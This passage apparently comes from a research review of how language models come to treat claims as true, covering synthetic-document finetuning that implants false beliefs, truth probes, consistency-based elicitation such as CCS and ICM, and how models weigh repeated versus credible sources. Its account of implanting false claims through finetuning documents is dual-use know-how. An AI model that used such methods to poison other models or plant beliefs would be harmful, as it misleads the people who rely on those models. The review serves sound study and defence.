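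*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it tested. It warned that the probes may still measure something other than truth, because pretraining mostly teaches models to imitate human text.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined cases where probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Often the probes were better calibrated when the model was uncertain, but did not give more answers that were both confident and correct. So even a good probe doesn't reveal what a model "really" thinks.

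### When invented things start to seem real

A simpler test is to ask the model directly whether something exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, prompt a model with "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Sutradhar and Roger used the same method to test whether SDF on one false claim affects a model's judgement of unrelated things.

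The comparison uses 24 famous fictional things, each matched with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and Gotham with Baltimore. It also uses 24 things made up for the study, matched in the same way, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine. The separation is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. The SDF figures are averages over 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on a different false claim.

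| Fictional things in the test | Separation before SDF | Separation after SDF | Probability that they are real, before | Probability that they are real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Newly invented | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.8% | 34.3% |

The models were as confident as before that real things were real. They became much more likely to accept invented things as real too, although the training documents had nothing to do with orrenite or the Ondari River. The models' treatment of famous fiction was largely unchanged.

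That protection has limits. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described an AI model with some unusual behaviour, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53 percent chance, up from 3 percent. Training the same model on false facts reduced the separation between real and invented things from 87 to 67 points, while the documents about behaviours reduced it to 31. The documents about behaviours often contain invented companies, people and products, and the model may have learned that unfamiliar names in confident prose usually belong to real things, but that doesn't explain why it also began to treat Harry Potter as possibly real.

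It made a large difference when in training a model read the documents. In one comparison, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the documents before teaching it to follow instructions. The finished model believed in the companies and products the documents described, but its belief in unrelated inventions was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model that had never read the documents. The researchers suspect that SDF on a finished chatbot damages what the later stages of training taught it. If they are right, some of the credulity in SDF experiments is a side effect of the method, and models that read false documents during pretraining may not show it.

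Truth probes also showed a narrower gap between real and invented things. In Qwen3-14B, the gap fell from 30 points to about 10. Unlike with the direct question, most of the change came from real things, whose average score fell from 76 to 60 percent, while the average for invented things rose only from 45 to 50 percent.

Earlier work tracking how an implanted claim affected related beliefs in two small Llama models found a similar loss for plain facts. Before training, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model gave obviously true statements an average score of 0.90 and obviously false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. SDF on a false claim reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on which of three claims was used. Training on ordinary conversations left the original gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. Since the mathematical text wasn't teaching false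 claims, the loss may have more to do with unusual training text than with falsehood.

A model trained with SDF can still recognise falsehoods other than the one it learned. Sutradhar and Roger used a technique that translates activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among the top ten. When the original model read a false claim in its prompt, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. For an SDF model, the average was 0.006 on the false claim it had learned and 0.324 on false claims that other models had learned. It represented its own false claim much like a true one and the others as false, though less strongly than the original model did.

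### What marks fiction as fiction

A story's coherence doesn't show whether it is fiction, since a realistic novel can be as consistent as a history book. But famous stories are widely written about. Encyclopedias describe Hogwarts as a fictional school, reviewers discuss the author's choices, and film listings name the actors. A model trained on these texts can learn that Hogwarts is fictional the same way it learns that Surat is in India. Similarly, later textbooks describe the ether as an abandoned theory. In both cases, the evidence that the claims are fictional or abandoned comes from outside the texts that make them.

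The entity test is broadly consistent with this explanation. A model has seen no text about orrenite, so it can reject orrenite only because the name is unfamiliar. This tendency to reject unfamiliar names weakened considerably after training on unrelated documents. Famous fiction, which outside text identifies as fiction, stayed well separated from reality in the same models, although the Harry Potter result in Qwen3-14B shows that even this knowledge can fail.

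Models also learn from fiction that carries no such commentary. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used generated news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other web-style documents about invented events, avoiding fantasy and science fiction. The researchers trained several base models on ordinary web text mixed with these documents, which made up 5 percent of each training batch. The models became better at answering questions about the events, and they learned more from varied documents than from structured lists of the same facts. The researchers caution that the models may have picked up general patterns in the invented text as well as individual facts. They didn't examine whether the models took the events to be real. But an ordinary question about an event assumes that it happened, so a model that answers as the documents do is presenting fiction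 as fact.

Llama 3.3 70B could recognise the documents as machine-written but still came to believe their claims after training, which also weakened this ability. Slocum and colleagues found that each SDF model rated documents about the false claim it was trained on as more realistic than the original model had. For two claims, including one about the Kansas abortion vote, the SDF models rated the documents as more realistic than a sample of ordinary web pages.

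Warnings at the top of those documents didn't stop the model from learning the more plausible claims either, so how the outside information reaches the model matters. An encyclopedia entry makes "fictional" part of what the model learns about Hogwarts, and other texts repeat the point in different words. A nearly identical warning on every document may teach the model little about the particular claim below it.

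Some markers limit the damage to a model's ability to distinguish real things from unreal ones. Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of every training document, which the model received as input but was not trained to produce. With the tag, belief in famous fictional things averaged 26 percent instead of 52 percent, and belief in invented things averaged 28 percent instead of 59 percent. Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned model, whose training also marked each claim, kept a separation of 0.842 on invented things, compared with 0.620 for ordinary SDF. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of documents, most of them about false claims, but its training also included ordinary conversations meant to preserve its normal behaviour.

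A direct test of the explanation would be to train two models on the same novels and give only one of them the reviews, encyclopedia entries and film listings. None of these studies did that, and it would be hard with famous books because commentary on them is spread throughout the web.

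## Finding truth by consistency alone

A supervised truth probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. People can't provide labels for questions they can't answer, so some researchers instead require a model's answers to agree with one another. These methods use coherence as the test of truth, which opens them to the objections philosophers raised against coherentism.

### A statement and its negation

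In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without labels. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded a model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", since a probe could otherwise just detect the last word.

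The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability *p*⁻. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The consistency term, before the plus sign, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term, after the plus sign, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. For the question about cats, the loss works out as follows.

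| *p*⁺ (cats are mammals) | *p*⁻ (cats are not mammals) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe can have a perfect loss whether it is certain that cats are mammals or certain that they are not. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the loss does not determine which answer is true. In their tests, they tried both readings of each probe and kept the more accurate one.

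CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias toward one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

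### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have zero loss. If *h* is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, the probabilities *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The property could be that the answer is yes, or that the question contains the letter *q*.

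This is the alternative systems objection in mathematical form. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer twenty questions with a confident yes or no. All of them have zero loss, but only one is entirely correct. Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for imperfect probes. After correcting a bias in the loss, they showed that any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and any chosen set of answers.

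The proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, a probe tends to pick up whatever property is most prominent in the activations, which may well be truth. So Farquhar and colleagues added a distraction to movie reviews that a probe had to classify as positive or negative, ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word every time.

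In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews, and gave her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented her beliefs, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether two words in the prompt matched. Another prompt avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test question. It showed her classifying texts correctly except for those about companies, which she misclassified on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer.

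Burns and colleagues argued that few properties other than truth would be consistent in the required way. Farquhar and colleagues replied that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and superstitions, and those beliefs can be consistent too. The role-play experiments with Llama 3.3 70B later found such a direction for the beliefs of characters from past eras. Stricter consistency requirements would not exclude these beliefs if the doctrine behind them is coherent.

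Consistency may not have produced the original results. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which activations vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, to remove distractions like Alice's opinion. This method still relies on truth being the most prominent remaining property.

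### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a more demanding kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples together, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems that may be right or wrong. It looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score:

*U*(*D*) = *α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

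Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from the others. The program hides one label, shows the model the other labelled examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the total is −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.6, the total is −2.04. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. The weight *α* starts at 50.

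Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling the claims false, true, false, true produces no contradictions, but neither does reversing all four labels. ICM chooses the labels that favor honesty and correct code because the model learned in pretraining to associate the word "harmless" with them.

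Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the drop and the longer the search has run.

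The program can revisit examples it has already labelled, so a bad start usually does limited damage. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the finished labels and compared the results with those from training on reference labels.

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
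| Judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The reference labels were correct answers except in the task about replies, where each came from a single human annotator. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

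They also designed a task that ICM should fail. They pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can only bring out a concept already salient to the model.

### How much of the success is due to coherence

Random errors make a set of labels less coherent, so the effect of coherence can be tested with accuracy held equal. Wen and colleagues changed labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the model did substantially worse with the randomly changed labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran the same comparison on opinion surveys, where a model had to predict how a country or a political group would answer. The more coherent examples led to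 predictions about eight points better than equally accurate but less coherent ones. On the survey of countries, the accurate but incoherent examples were no more useful than having none.

Models therefore generalise better from coherent examples than from equally accurate incoherent ones. But the score measures coherence by how predictable the labels are to the model, so a label that fits the model's existing beliefs also scores as more coherent. The comparison changes coherence and prior plausibility together, and it doesn't show that the model gives too much weight to either.

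Mahbub and colleagues also used the same model and method to obtain one coherent set of answers for Democrats and a different one for Republicans. This is useful for predicting opinions. But if the two groups disagree about a fact, at most one set can be right about it, and a high score would not show which.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) doubt that mutual predictability is essential to ICM. Showing a model two examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent of the improvement that correct examples gave, probably because the examples made the task clearer. A simple method that reuses the model's predictions as examples for the next round, and removes contradictions between rounds, recovered 83 to 100 percent. This method never calculates mutual predictability, although reusing predictions may raise it indirectly.

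They also found a flaw in the test about misconceptions. Its rule against contradictions forced answers to share a label if they were in fact both true or both false, so the rule relied on the correct labels. If the model recognised one absurd answer as false, the rule could correct the model's labels for several others, so the result is not evidence that coherence alone can find the truth. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM program on the task about replies, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent, and a user without the correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

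In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods, including CCS and the reuse of a model's own predictions, on harder data. Adding a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than two. On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. Methods trained on labels for easier questions had the same trouble, so a little outside supervision is not always enough.

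### Where the missing supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why methods like ICM can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to all of them together, so the most coherent set is the one that takes the fewest bits to store. They prove a lower limit on accuracy that is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. On this account, the supervision comes from the pretraining text. They caution that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice.

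One of their examples also shows how coherence can mislead. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest split evenly among four combinations, pairing mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, 35 percent to 30, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most common combination is mayonnaise on both, at 30 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for mustard and ketchup.

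Now suppose these are shares of texts answering two factual questions, where mustard and ketchup stand for the true answers and mayonnaise stands for a crank doctrine's answer to both. Each true answer is more common than the doctrine's, but the doctrine is the most coherent choice because its followers always give the same pair of answers, while other writers are often right about one question and wrong about the other.

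Coherence is a better guide to truth when errors have no common pattern. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and others that were deliberately wrong but convincing. When a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. The researchers hadn't told GPT-5 to make the same mistake throughout. Krestnikov's small models had shown no preference for truth over errors that all followed one rule, so this test could also fail against such errors.

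### Training a model on its own conclusions

Consistency can also determine what a model is trained on. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) starts from a statement, which the model itself may have written. The model writes statements that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates how likely each is to be true. A program then finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels consistent with these logical relations, and the model trains on the result.

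For example, a model might give "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a probability of 0.6, the consequence that the UK is famous for country music 0.2, and the contradictory claim that the music comes from the American South 0.9. If the original statement is true, the consequence must be true and the contradictory claim false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the original statement is false, the consequence can be false and the contradictory claim true, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore labels the original statement false, even though the model rated it more likely true than false.

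The same step can spread an error. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the market fire of 1742, but only 0.4 to the consequence that traders lost their stalls that year. Accepting both claims has a probability of 0.32, while rejecting both has a probability of 0.12, so the model will train on the lost stalls as well as the fire.

On a test of factual claims, the full method without human labels raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 71.7 to 83.5 percent. Leaving out the consistency step reduced this to 77.5 percent. But training only on the starting statements, without any consequences or contradictions, reached 80.0 percent, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on logical relations between statements.

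Akyürek and colleagues also proved a condition under which a simplified version of this training, without the consistency step, must help. Let *p*\* be the minimum probability that the model is right about the related question it starts from. Training raises accuracy on a new question if a correct related answer in the prompt multiplies the chance of a correct answer by at least 1/*p*\*. If *p*\* is 0.8, a model that is right 60 percent of the time would have to be right at least 75 percent of the time after seeing a correct related answer. The required improvement grows as *p*\* falls. If *p*\* is below the model's current accuracy on the new question, no improvement can meet the condition, because a probability can't exceed one.

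### Consistent authors, inconsistent model

A model can contradict itself even if none of the writers it learned from did. This could happen if, for example, it learned from three chroniclers who disagree about the order in which a fire, a flood and a plague struck a town.

| Chronicler | Order of events | Fire before flood? | Flood before plague? | Plague before fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fire, flood, plague | yes | yes | no |
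| B | flood, plague, fire | no | yes | yes |
| C | plague, fire, flood | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | none | yes | yes | yes |

Each chronicle is consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. Most chronicles put the fire before the flood, most put the flood before the plague, and most put the plague before the fire. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) argue that language models run into this problem because they learn sentence by sentence. They simulated groups of authors who each held a consistent view of how to order some items, and trained small models on what these authors wrote in an artificial language. A model's confidence in a sentence mostly matched the share of authors who accepted it. The models' contradictions were about as frequent and severe as those in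 the authors' combined votes.

Betz and Richardson then had each model write out what followed from a few of its beliefs and trained it on the results. The contradictions became much rarer, and the beliefs settled into a stable state. The researchers compare this to reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts beliefs to one another until they fit. They leave open whether the same mechanism explains contradictions in large models trained on natural language.

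A model can become consistent without becoming right. In the example, giving up any one of the three majority judgements leaves a consistent order, and each of these orders belongs to one of the chroniclers. Choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as a dated burial register. If all the texts came from one author, or from authors who copied one another, the conflict would not arise, so a corpus with a single source has an advantage on any measure of consistency.

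### When agreement corrects errors and when it entrenches them

A simple calculation shows how these methods depend on a model's starting beliefs. Suppose five statements must be either all true or all false, and a method gives all five the label that the model initially gave to most of them.

| Chance that each initial judgement is right | Result if errors are independent | Result if errors always occur together |
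|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 60% | 68% | 60% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |

Enforcing consistency helps when most of a model's judgements are right and the errors are scattered. It makes matters worse when most judgements are wrong, and changes nothing when all the errors have one cause. The worst case is a model that has absorbed most of a coherent false system. Its few remaining true beliefs are the ones that don't fit, so a method that removes contradictions will tend to remove those true beliefs.

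Judging by consistency alone would also count against the documents about the flood of 1751. Two of the writers disagree about the day, which makes their accounts less consistent but also suggests that they did not copy each other. The pages about the market fire contain no such disagreement.

One remedy is to have people label selected cases. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM worked poorly for groups that are probably underrepresented in the training text. Human labels helped more when they covered the questions the model was least certain about than when they covered arbitrarily chosen ones. But choosing questions by uncertainty could miss a coherent set of false claims, since the claims predict one another well and the model may be confident about all of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has correct labels to compare with, such a failure can go unnoticed until it does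 serious harm.

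## Repetition against reputation in documents a model reads

Checking claims only for consistency ignores their sources, which documents often identify. A parish burial register deserves more trust about a flood than an anonymous post, and retrieval software can put both in the same prompt. If they disagree, a model could favor the claim whose source seems more reliable or the claim that appears more often.

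### Which sources models favor

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about invented subjects such as people, buildings and products. The two tables in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born on October 15, 1986, in the first table and on August 14, 1987, in the second. Both dates are plausible, and no model could have learned the answer in training because she doesn't exist. The researchers also invented the sources, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the user @AthleticStub3286, so the only evidence of a source's reliability was its type.

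The model had to pick one version by answering A or B. The researchers measured how naming the sources changed the probability of its answer:

source preference = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 52 percent when neither table names a source. If that rises to 70 percent when the 1986 date comes from the registry and the 1987 date from the social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 18 percentage points. Subtracting the 52 percent removes any preference for the date itself. Many models also tended to choose a table because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

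Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or relabeled the answers. Every model also favored a table with any named source over one marked "No source available", even if the source was an unknown user. A name, like a citation, suggests that someone could check the claim, but these models could not.

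All the models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The preference between newspapers vanished when the same numbers appeared as article IDs, so large numbers alone did not explain it.

These preferences are for types of source, but a source's track record is better evidence of its reliability. Zhang and colleagues tested models with two sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four of eight. Swapping the two records shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points, Grok 4.3's by 73 and Kimi K2.6's by 88.

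A model's answer about which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with choices in 195 cases. In 139, the model stated a stronger preference than its choices showed, but for the same source. In 38, its stated preference was for one source and its choices favored the other.

### What happens when the weaker source repeats itself

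The preference for institutions disappeared when the competing claim was repeated. Schuster and colleagues gave the models one table from a government agency and a conflicting version from social media, and strengthened the social media version in three ways. The last column shows the average change in source preference across the models.

| Social media version | Copies of the table | Users named | Change in preference |
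|---|---|---|---|
| One user, same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |
| Two users above a single table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Two users, each with a copy | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

When the table appeared twice, every model favored the social media version, whether one user or two had supplied it. When two users shared one copy of the table, the models still favored the government's version. The apparent deference to a majority was therefore mostly an effect of repeated text. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving more weight to a second user, who might be a second witness, than to a second copy from the same user.

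Most models even favored a repeated table with no source over a sourced table that appeared only once. Repetition had the strongest effect when neither version had a source, so source labels still had some influence.

The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

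The test forced models to choose an answer to questions that had no right answer. Even with the option "Can't be answered" added, eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10 percent of the probability on average when the tables named no sources, although it was the only justified answer. The models also had no chance to reason before answering, and none is newer than 2025.

In other tests, the effect of repetition depended on whether the wording varied. When Metales and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the option to answer "Unsure", it accepted 11 percent of false claims after one report, 59 percent after three identical copies and 100 percent after three differently worded reports. The model seems to have partly discounted exact copies, but not paraphrases.

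### What a model must know to discount a copy

When a user posts Sarah Kim's birth date twice, the second post adds no more evidence than a witness who copies another. But two reports from one source can be separate observations, as when a miller measures the height of a flood on two mornings, although a faulty measuring stick could make both wrong. To weigh the reports correctly, a reader has to know that they share a source, how reliable that source is, and how far errors in one report carry over to the next.

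Shao and colleagues put all this information into their prompts, but Claude Haiku 5.5, running without its reasoning mode, used it much less well than the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when the prompt implied that a source's later reports could only repeat its first, Haiku treated three agreeing reports from that source as worth about 2.9 independent ones, though they were worth only one. Telling Haiku to count each source once improved its answers in this case but made them worse when the reports erred independently.

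Zhang and colleagues also stated which observation each message came from. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 percentage points, and having another person pass on the same report moved them by 6. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one moved them by 59. This model came much closer to treating repetition correctly than the older ones in Schuster's test, though it also had explicit information about origins. A separate observation moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points, although that model had barely responded to independence in another part of the same benchmark. Evidently, a model that responds to independence in one arrangement of reports may not do so in another.

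Stating plainly that reports share an origin helps some models but not others. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With the note, Gemini Flash accepted 79 percent of false claims after three copies and 20 percent after ten. The note made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. When the wording varied between reports, Flash accepted 97 percent of the claims despite the note.

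Sometimes a model uses relevant information only when the prompt repeats it. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping track records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organising those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Neither change had any real effect on how the smaller Qwen3.5-9B used track records.

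In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found a similar gap between checking an answer and using the result. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. In their experiments, models also accepted a proposed answer more readily if they had already found it likely. This tendency can hide another form of double counting. If a model learned about the market fire from the enthusiast's pages and later retrieves one of them, its memory and the document agree only because they share a source.

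### Training a model to ignore repetition

Since instructions were not enough, Schuster and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way whether or not a table appears twice. They kept one copy of the model fixed as a teacher and trained another as a student. The teacher received only the pair of tables without repetition. The student also received a version with one table repeated, and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities in both cases. The repeated version had 80 percent of the training weight. The researchers trained for a further 200 steps on only pairs without repetition, to preserve the original source preferences.

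The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. The researchers also added a prompt asking the finetuned model to consider the sources. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

| Conflict | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after |
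|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent, and the model kept at least 72.5 percent of its original preference for government sources. Repeating a table had a larger effect than this preference before the training and a smaller effect afterwards, though only slightly smaller in the conflict with social media.

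This remedy has so far worked on one small model and exact copies of tables, which a simple program could have removed beforehand. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it works on realistic documents, where copies differ in wording. The remedy also preserves whatever source preferences the teacher has. The researchers point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since institutions can be wrong and a private individual may know more about a subject.

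### Learning which sources to trust during training

When a model answers from what it learned in training, the original document is no longer in its context. The source's reliability could still affect the model's answers if training on a reliable document changed them more than training on an unreliable one. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They call it implicit meta-learning because the model learns which kinds of text to learn from, although this isn't part of its training objective.

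The main experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. The researchers replaced most of the names with random strings, called aliases. They also wrote definitions that named the person an alias stood for, and began each one with a tag, another random string.

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers. Definitions with one tag always fit the answers: *xyz* is Cleopatra, and *xyz* was a queen. Definitions with the other tag never did: *abc* is Socrates, but *abc* lived in the United Kingdom.
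2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions about them.
3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered slightly more accurately about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, and the difference was statistically clear over 20 runs. It predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how it used a definition rather than whether it memorised the words.

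The effect depended on how well the tag had predicted reliability in the first stage. When each tag came with correct and incorrect definitions equally often, the model ignored the tags. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on them more than on whether a definition fit the answers it had seen, so it absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than correct ones with the bad tag.

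The researchers could not fully explain the effect. One hypothesis is that, after the first stage, training on a reliable definition shifts the model's weights in much the same direction as training on the corresponding questions would, so learning the definition also improves the answers. Their measurements partly support this. Another hypothesis is that the model looks up a definition's tag when it answers, but in the main set-up a probe on the model's activations could not identify which tag a definition had carried.

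When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. Some of the effect may therefore be learned distrust of the unreliable tag rather than learned trust in the reliable one.

In this experiment, a tag was reliable if it predicted other text in the corpus, with no comparison to anything outside the corpus. This standard could favor coherent false systems. The enthusiast's chronicle of the market fire helps predict his biography of the mayor, whereas the burial register helps predict hardly any other text. A model that learned to trust text because it helps predict other text could come to trust the chronicle more than the register. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support" from conspiracy theories could mislead models, but they did not test this.

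### Later and related tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the result with other models, including Llama 2 7B, and with questions about films and books. The effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, although the models' general accuracy also fell. All of these experiments used artificial data.

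*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a related test on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of them, the training text also contained an unsourced description that matched one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When TechNews had matched the unsourced description for about 75 percent of the first 40, the model gave TechNews's description 92 percent of the time. When TechNews had matched for 90 percent, the model gave its description every time.

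That experiment had only one stage of training, so it shows that the model could choose the better source's claim but doesn't show that it learned more from new documents by that source. It also tested only whether the model could recall the right description. Early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that both results occur because the model infers a source's reliability from how well its claims account for other training data. This explanation describes the behavior but does not provide a new test of it.

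Studies of pretraining come closer to real conditions, but they measure training efficiency rather than what a model believes. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared ordinary pretraining with pretraining in which each document came with its web address. A model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the average test performance of one trained on 100 billion without them. Adding a score for each document's educational quality did not noticeably speed up training.

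*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) likens web addresses to a fixed string that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) placed before useful documents. They argued that the string helped models recognise good sources. But a web address also reveals a document's likely subject and style, and faster learning doesn't show that a model believes a reliable site over an unreliable one when they conflict.

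### Why credible names made no difference in synthetic documents

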